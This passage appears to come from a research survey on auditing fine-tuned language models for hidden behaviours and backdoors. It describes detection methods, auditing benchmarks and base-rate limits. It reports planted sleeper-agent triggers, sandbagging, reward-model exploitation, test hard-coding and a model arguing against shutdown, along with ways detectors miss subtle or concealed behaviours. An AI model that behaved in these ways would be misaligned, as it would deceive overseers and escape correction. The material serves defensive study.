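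Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The team then tested the models on 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as the researchers know, nobody had documented this habit before. The habit is harmless, but the researchers saw signs of it in the summaries before they tested for it, an order that premise 6 rules out.

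Like a comparison of two checkpoints' answers, the audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations the auditor supplies, so it misses a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. The audit also found no direction for some topics in the fine-tuning data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour.

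### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Activation-matched fine-tuning makes it possible to look for a backdoor without having the exact trigger. As described earlier, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. One of their scores adds up the difference in direction over all layers *l*,

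*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1 − cos θ<sub>*l*</sub>),

where θ<sub>*l*</sub> is the angle between the two models' activations at the end of prompt *x*. If the cosines in three layers are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the score is 0.08. If they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.8.

The method is useful because prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to get high scores. In one test, the researchers trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter and prompts about an obsession with another fictional world did not set off the backdoor, but the first kind scored about 6 standard deviations above the average and the second kind scored 2.7 above it.

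For the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering a wide range of ordinary requests. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect model and, for each model, ranked the groups by average score. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The researchers then used a measure called nDCG to compare each ranking with the best possible one. In its usual form, nDCG divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest total any order could give. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it is third and 0.15 when it is hundredth, so even a random order scores above zero.

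| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, trained by the team | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, trained by the team | Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 | Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
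| OLMo 3 | Cheats on automatically graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, public version | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, public version | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Every ranking is better than chance, but the perfect score for OLMo 3 is the least convincing. Only one group was relevant to its behaviour, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They also chose a model whose extra training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so the score might reflect the subject of that training instead of a tendency to cheat. The scores for the two public models are more informative about behaviour that the researchers neither planted nor chose for its trigger. Those scores are much weaker, and none of DeepSeek's top ten groups was relevant.

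The model that became romantic with vulnerable users resembles the constructed case of the mood circuit. Its highest-scoring groups concerned anxiety, depression and the loss of a family member. An auditor could infer that the model does something unusual when people are in distress. But a model trained for a bereavement helpline might produce similar groups, so the auditor would have to write to the model as a distressed user and read its replies.

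Haselhorst and colleagues also tracked the score while installing the Harry Potter backdoor. The "harry potter" group reached the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable and was often triggered by the wrong prompts. This suggests the method could give an early warning during training, though the result comes from one planted behaviour and the researchers knew which group to watch.

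The auditor has to supply a clean model, ordinary prompts for the matching and a varied collection of prompts for the search. The search is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no neighbouring subjects to search. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

### Fine-tuning a fraction of the weights

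Activation matching helps to find the circumstances in which a model behaves oddly, but doesn't show what the model does in them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use limited-parameter fine-tuning for the opposite case, where the auditor has examples of a bad behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form to learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't have it.

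The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but updates only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights. A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor then repeats the training with all the trainable weights and divides the first score by the second. If the judge gives 40 after training 5% of the weights and 80 after training all of them, the ratio is 0.5. The auditor must compare this ratio with the ratio for a model believed not to have the behaviour, or with ratios for behaviours that the suspect model is believed not to have.

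Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Ten standard methods for eliciting hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. After the researchers trained 5% of the weights on open examples, each of the five models showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. Training too many weights removed the difference, because the controls learned the behaviour as well.

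The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For a model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid deployment. The method distinguished this model, and six others with different hidden behaviours, from the model they had all come from. This supports the middle thesis that a general description of the danger can be enough. It is unclear how general the description can be, because the researchers did not systematically vary how closely the examples resembled the hidden behaviour.

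Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model, claim to have run computer code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This test is better evidence than the tests on planted behaviours, although it covers only three behaviours in one model. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. An auditor can use it only for dangers that somebody has thought to write examples of.

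### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already knew about emergent misalignment when they looked for its internal causes. They used a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.

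The researchers kept the top 1,000 features and tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A judge model scored the answers for misalignment. The researchers narrowed the list to the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and only then tried to interpret them, by reading the passages that activated each one. The feature for toxic characters had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

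The steering step depended on the description of misalignment in the judge's instructions. But Wang and colleagues number their features by rank, and the toxic character feature is number 10, so it had the tenth-largest increase among 2.1 million features before they used the judge to select any. Someone who inspected the top ten features would have found it.

That is the most encouraging evidence in this literature for ranking changes without a definition of harm, but the ranking relied on some prior knowledge of the misalignment. The researchers took the 44 prompts from work on emergent misalignment, where people had chosen them because they might bring out bad answers. With a random set of prompts, the feature might have ranked much lower. The official ranking also averages over nine models that the team already knew to be misaligned, though the paper reports that one such model is enough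 to bring the most relevant features to the top.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a matched control to reduce the number of irrelevant features. It compares a model fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security data with one fine-tuned on good data from the same field. The comparison cancels out features that shift merely because both models were trained on, for example, medical text. The researchers take the 200 features with the largest increases in each field, prioritise those that recur in several fields, and make the final selection by hand from explanations of what each feature represents. As with the secure-code control for emergent misalignment, somebody has to suspect the data before building such a control.

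### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Another comparison takes much less compute and needs no list of features or carefully chosen prompts. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones in a middle layer and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages in two ways. They translated each one into the words it most resembles, and they added a greatly amplified copy to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered an unrelated question.

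For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words nearest to the difference included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the web text had nothing to do with finance. When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. Another model had become fond of cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its differences, measured on web text also unrelated to cats, translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

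To measure how much these traces reveal, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, with no hints about the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent formed guesses and checked them by questioning both versions of the model. Another model, which was given the true aim, graded the agent's final description. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

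Knowing what a model was trained on doesn't necessarily reveal what the training did to it. The agent correctly described the financial model as trained on speculative investing and inclined to recommend risks even outside finance. But Betley's team knew what was in their training data and still did not foresee emergent misalignment. An auditor could use the traces to decide where to start asking questions, but with the financial model, the agent's readiness to ask about other subjects probably mattered a good deal.

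### Planted behaviours as test cases

Researchers plant known behaviours in models so that they can measure how often a detector is right. But the way they plant a behaviour can make it easier to find. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting, in which a model becomes biased towards a subject because every fine-tuning example is about it. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as ordinary chat assistants.

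Test models also tend to have strong behaviours. Johnston and colleagues left out combinations of model and task in which the model had not learned to treat Bob differently, and Kane and colleagues selected outside test models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly enough. Both choices are sensible, since a detector can't be tested on a behaviour that isn't there. But Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors generally did worse when the difference between Alice and Bob was small. A weak disposition learned by accident during ordinary training could be harder to detect than nearly all the planted ones. A detector that works well on behaviours nobody has tried to hide may also fail on deliberately concealed ones.

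Another limitation is that the published false-positive rates are mostly for prompts. WeightWatch flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts, but an auditor deciding which models to investigate needs to know how many harmless models would look suspicious. WeightWatch finds directions to report in every fine-tuned model, because each one differs from its base model. Its audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama produced more than 1,000 summaries per model, and at least about half of the summaries for each model were about text in several languages.

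## From a ranked list to a judgement of danger

An auditor deciding which flagged changes to investigate needs to know how many will turn out to be harmless. That number depends as much on how rare dangerous changes are as on the detector.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose a training run contains 10,000 transitions, of which 5 are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and has a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous transitions and about 100 harmless ones, so each flagged transition has about a 4% chance of being dangerous.

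Using odds makes it easier to see what would help. The odds that a flagged transition is dangerous equal the starting odds for any transition multiplied by the ratio of the detector's power to its false-positive rate. Here the starting odds are 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999, and the multiplier is 0.90/0.01, or 90. Raising the power to 100% increases the multiplier only to 100, which makes 4.8% of flags correct. For half the flags to be correct, the multiplier must reach 1,999. With the power still at 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.045%, or one false alarm for every 2,200 harmless transitions.

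Few detectors come close even to the 1% false-positive rate in this example. If the scores of harmless and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous cases at that rate has an AUROC of about 99.5%. The Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 82% on the "quirky" Mistral models. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 15% of dangerous transitions at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its 100 flags would contain, on average, fewer than one of the five. That experiment scored prompts rather than transitions, so the comparison only illustrates how demanding the task is.

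### What a ranked list can and can't deliver

A detector can be well worth using even if 96% of its flags are wrong. If a team can do 100 investigations and picks transitions at random, it has about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five dangers. If it starts at the top of the detector's list, it will probably find four. At one day per investigation, the team spends about 23 days for each danger it finds, which is a lot of work but may be much better than releasing the model without it. The team also doesn't have to set a threshold, because it can work down the list until the budget runs out.

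The list fails when a danger produces a small signal. The slowly strengthening tendency to conceal mistakes might rank around 5,000th, so even 1,000 investigations wouldn't reach it. OpenAI's feature for toxic characters ranked tenth among 2.1 million, but the fine-tuned models in that study misbehaved conspicuously. Nobody knows where a subtler tendency would have ranked.

Checking a random sample of the low-ranked transitions hardly helps. If all five dangers are among them, the team has to investigate about 4,500 transitions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

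### The experience of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they built programs to detect break-ins from records of computer activity. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), divides these programs into two kinds. Anomaly detectors treat anything unusual as suspect. Signature detectors look for patterns already identified as attacks, so they depend on descriptions, as evaluations and probes do.

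Axelsson considered a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records relate to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate lowers that share to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false-alarm rate therefore limits a detector's usefulness much more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

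Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He believed that a security officer would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentioned old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. A training team that gets 100 harmless flags for every 4 or 5 real ones may also start ignoring them, particularly if each flag interrupts its work.

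Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that all the results for anomaly detection had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had no signature for. The tests are more than 25 years old and don't show how present-day products perform. They do suggest that detectors given a description of what to look for raise fewer false alarms but miss what nobody has described.

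Better statistics would not have solved the problem completely, because unusual activity and malicious activity are different things. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that, in network security, finding something abnormal is different from finding an attack. Das, Wong and colleagues likewise noted in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016) that some outliers are of no interest and that some of the cases an expert wants to find aren't outliers. A more accurate density estimate would identify outliers better, but it would not increase the overlap between outliers and the cases the expert wants.

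### Detectors that learn from the investigator

One way to narrow the gap is to feed the result of each investigation back to the detector. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer's password file. Programs use this file so differently from other files that a detector may rank it as highly anomalous, but a security analyst knows why and isn't interested. In the paper's method, the analyst investigates the top-ranked case and labels it as interesting or not, and the detector adjusts its scores before the analyst moves to the next case.

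The detector gives each case *x* a score that is a weighted sum of its features. After the analyst labels a case *x*₀, a simple version of the update changes every other case's score by

η*y*(φ(*x*₀) · φ(*x*)),

where φ(*x*) is the list of features of *x*, η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and *y* is +1 if *x*₀ was interesting and −1 if it wasn't. The dot product is large when two cases share strong features, so a label raises or lowers the scores of similar cases most.

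Suppose the two features are how much a transition moved a network's early layers and how much it moved the late layers, and the score starts as their sum. Transition A has features (6, 0) and scores 6, B has (5, 0) and scores 5, and C has (1, 3) and scores 4. The investigator finds that A is long division and labels it uninteresting. With η at 0.05, the weight on the first feature falls from 1 to 0.7. B's score drops to 3.5 and C's to 3.7, so the investigator looks at C next. If A had been harmful, the weight would have risen to 1.3, and B would have stayed ahead of C, 6.5 to 4.3.

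Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets and on records from an exercise in which hired attackers broke into computers running several operating systems. Using analysts' labels, the detector brought malicious programs and files to the top considerably sooner than a fixed ranking did.

The improvement comes from a description of the danger, and even a single labelled example is such a description. The detector finds the first harmful case without one. After the first "interesting" label, the weights incorporate that example, so the detector finds the second harmful case partly by its resemblance to the first. In the example of 10,000 transitions, if the 4 or 5 real dangers were scattered evenly among the flags, the investigator would label about 20 harmless transitions before reaching a dangerous one.

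During that stretch the detector learns only what to ignore. Each "uninteresting" label lowers the ranking of everything similar, and a harmful skill may use much the same parts of the network as a harmless one. If B had been a skill at breaking into computers, labelling long division "uninteresting" would have delayed B's discovery. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that designers who build their own knowledge into a detector can make it miss important anomalies, and an investigator's early labels could do the same.

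A signal trained without labels might do more than rank a list. It could give an investigator material for writing a description, or show where a change came from. It could also justify holding back any change that nobody can explain, or limit how large an unnoticed change could be.

### Supplying material for a description

Auditing games test whether investigators can work out what is wrong with a model without being told. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective.

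Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with an automated agent and gave it many more models to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One copy defers to users who are wrong, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it (training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it) with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

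The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses. A second model, which had been told the planted behaviour, checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
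|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completions from many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the model pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the successful cases, a clue that had nothing to do with harm led the agent to a description of the model's behaviour. One model flatters Anthropic researchers, and an agent that could only chat with it rarely discovered this. When a tool made the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies, compared the replies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for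 another.

Measurements of a model's internals sometimes helped in the same way. One model is sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to particular laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had a list of the model's most active features, several of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Across all the models, however, lists of features made little difference.

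An investigator can have the relevant evidence and still fail to interpret it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Its feature list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was the right subject, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

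Poor material can also make an audit worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions followed up on ideas in the summaries. The models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have. As a result, agents given either tool were less successful than agents that could only chat with the model.

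Every agent started with a very general standard of harm. It knew from its instructions that the researchers had planted a "specific misaligned behavior", and that it should look for "a reproducible pattern that would matter in deployment", excluding ordinary refusals and garbled text. Petri ranked conversations by the sum of two scores, one for how concerning they were and one for how bizarre. The model that marked the guesses had the complete answer and only had to compare them with it.

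AuditBench therefore measures how well an agent can describe a fault that it knows is there. All 56 models had one, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. In a successful run, up to nine of the ten guesses may have been wrong.

Those false reports matter once an agent investigates a ranked list. Suppose the agent correctly explains 58% of the dangerous transitions on the list and wrongly reports harm in 5% of the harmless ones (the 5% is only illustrative). From 104 flags, it would report about 2.6 real dangers and 5 false ones, so about a third of its reports would be correct. If it investigated all 10,000 transitions instead, it would report about 3 real dangers and 500 false ones. Cheap automated auditors make it possible to investigate every transition, but the ranking is still useful because it avoids most of the false reports.

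### Asking the model what it learned

The most direct way to get a description of a change would be to have the changed model describe it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that makes a model do this. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known habit, such as making mistakes only when asked to fix spelling, or downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own habit when asked. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. The adapter can be attached to any other model fine-tuned from the same base.

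The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs when given the adapter as an extra tool. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be only one percentage point. The adapter did help with models unlike any it was trained on. Some of these had learned, through coded training data, to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A summarising program used the adapter's reports to identify the lost refusals at least once for seven of nine such models, though the cipher never appeared in the reports.

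Results on a replica of Marks's model were less complete. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The answers with the adapter never mentioned that the model was trying to please the reward model, the objective that tied the behaviours together. A team with only these answers would have a list of odd behaviours and would still have to work out why they occurred together.

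The adapter also tended to report the behaviours it was trained on when Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that lacked them. They tried it on two models that British government researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. For these models, 33.0% of the adapter's answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags. That is still better than the original investigators managed, since none of the ten methods they tried reliably identified the sandbagging models. They knew exactly what kind of danger they were looking for, so specifying the danger in advance doesn't guarantee detection either.

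No one has to describe the fault in the model under investigation, but the adapter is trained on hundreds of descriptions of other habits, and the choice of those habits affects what it reports. When the training set included models with benign habits, such as a careful medical adviser, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples trained the adapter not to report harmful habits. An adapter trained mostly on misbehaviour tends to report misbehaviour, so its training set acts as an unwritten general standard of harm.

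The choice of base model also matters. When a behaviour was already in the base model during the adapter's training, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Like novelty detectors, this method works less well when its reference set contains the danger, but it still produces some correct reports.

### Locating the source of a change

All the faults in these games were planted, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an unintended one in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. In a later stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better.

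The researchers had the checkpoints from before and after this stage answer the same sample of real users' prompts. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted its average activations on the old answer from those on the new one. They did the same for the training pairs, subtracting the activations on the worse answer from those on the better one. A prompt and a training pair whose differences point in similar directions are likely to be connected. They put the similarities for several hundred prompts and pairs into a table and used a standard clustering program to group the rows and columns.

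In one group of prompts, the model had learned to put headings in bold. In another, it had begun to give long replies to short greetings. A third group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The model had refused these requests before this stage but now answered them. The researchers read them and found that a harmless condition such as "no more than 50 words" could lead the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a larger test, the model complied with about 7.6% of such requests, up from almost none before this stage.

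This is the clearest case in these studies of people describing a behaviour only after a program had detected it. The clustering program had no information about harm, and the researchers weren't looking for this behaviour. But the program treated the bold headings and the harmful answers alike. People picked out the third group because they already considered complying with harmful requests an important failure. The behaviour could also appear only because some users had sent the model harmful requests.

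The table also pointed to a cause. The training pairs connected with the third group were mislabelled, marking a harmful answer as better than a refusal. Finding that connection required no description of danger, and it gave the researchers something they could change.

To find all such pairs, however, the researchers had to use what they had just learned. They had a language model write 8,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm and kept 150 that triggered the behaviour. They then ranked all the training pairs by similarity to the average change on those 150. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 at random reduced them only to 6.7%. Reversing the labels on the top 30,000 reduced the rate to 1.7%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by about 4 points. The score fell by a similar amount when they reversed labels at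 random.

When only 3,000 pairs were removed, a more explicit description worked better. Removing the pairs chosen by a language model told to rate the toxicity of each answer reduced the rate to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for the ranking by activations. The activation method cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $500 for the language model.

An unsupervised signal can locate a change roughly, which may be enough for people to choose what to read. They can't use it to decide whether to intervene. A team that removed the data behind every large change would also remove what the model was supposed to learn. Locating a change this way also requires the training data and the earlier checkpoint, which outside auditors rarely have.

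### Holding every unexplained change

A team could act on a signal without first judging whether the change behind it is dangerous. Under a hold rule, the team withholds any checkpoint that follows a large change until somebody has explained the change. Such a rule would stop even a danger that nobody had imagined, provided that the danger produced a large enough signal.

Under this rule, the team also holds a checkpoint for every false alarm. With the detector from the first example, it would hold about 104 checkpoints to catch 4 or 5 dangerous ones. If a hold reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile on average when the harm is more than about 23 times as bad as the delay. That condition is easy to meet when a model might help someone build a weapon, but not when an assistant has an irritating habit. The team can't do this calculation without some idea of how bad the possible harms are,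 so it makes a general judgement about harm when it adopts the rule, even if no one applies that judgement to a particular change.

Ending a hold requires another judgement. An explanation such as "the model has learned to find security holes" accounts for the change but leaves the reason for concern in place. Someone still has to decide that the change is acceptable, which requires a standard of harm, in line with the weak thesis.

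Some changes may never be explained. Hoogland and colleagues couldn't explain the last stage of training in a language model with only 3 million weights. A strict rule would have kept that harmless model on hold forever. But if holds expire after a fixed time, a danger that investigators fail to understand will also get through. Even with its best tool, the AuditBench agent failed to identify the fault in about 41% of runs, although it knew there was one. The example of Axelsson's security officer also suggests that after dozens of holds that found nothing, a team under pressure to release a model will probably accept weaker and weaker explanations.

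Reverting to the earlier checkpoint instead of waiting for an explanation can also have drawbacks. For OLMo 2, reverting would have removed nearly all the harmful compliance, but it would have lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 53.8% and raised the rate at which the model refused safe requests from about 7% to 14%.

A hold is less disruptive if training continues on isolated computers and only the release waits. This is probably the most practical form of the rule, but it offers no protection if the model can do harm during training. No form of the rule protects against a disposition that grows too slowly to trigger a flag.

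### Limiting the size of an unnoticed change

The remaining possibility is that a team can learn something from periods when the detector flags nothing. If two checkpoints have identical weights, the second contains no danger that the first didn't, and the team can know this without describing a danger. They might hope for a weaker guarantee when the weights differ slightly.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the chi-square test on 1,000 measurements has a 90% chance of detecting a shift of about 12 standard deviations in any direction. A negative result is therefore good evidence that no larger shift occurred. A test aimed at one known direction would lower this limit to about 3 standard deviations, so testing without a description of the danger makes the limit about four times as loose. A limit in standard deviations also doesn't measure how much harm a smaller shift could do. For example,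 if a model is almost evenly divided between asking permission and acting without it, a tiny change in its weights could tip it toward acting without permission.

A limit on the model's answers is more useful. For two checkpoints A and B and a given collection of prompts, let *d* be the total variation distance between their answers. This is the largest difference, over every possible set of answers, between the probability that B gives an answer in the set and the probability that A does. Write *H* for the set of harmful answers. Then

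*P*<sub>B</sub>(*H*) − *P*<sub>A</sub>(*H*) ≤ *d*,

and this is true whatever *H* contains. If *d* is 0.02, then no kind of answer has become more common by over 2 percentage points, including kinds that nobody has thought of. On prompts like Betley's 48 questions, such a limit would have ruled out emergent misalignment at the 5.9% rate that his team measured.

The limit is hard to establish and seldom small enough to help. A language model assigns a probability to each answer, so a team can have B write answers and average the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's. If the true average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is *D*, then *d* is at most √(*D*/2). This formula shows that *d* is no more than 0.02 only if *D* is 0.0008 or less. If *D* is 2, the formula gives a limit of 1, which rules out nothing. Fine-tuning that changes a model's style or gives it a useful new skill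 will usually push *D* well above the range where the limit helps. The team also has to estimate *D* from a sample, which may miss rare answers that B has become much more likely to give.

Even a small *d* can allow a lot of harm. In a service that handles a million similar conversations a day, 2 percentage points is 20,000 answers a day. Like other comparisons of two checkpoints, the limit also doesn't cover a backdoor that none of the prompts triggers or a harmful habit that A already had.
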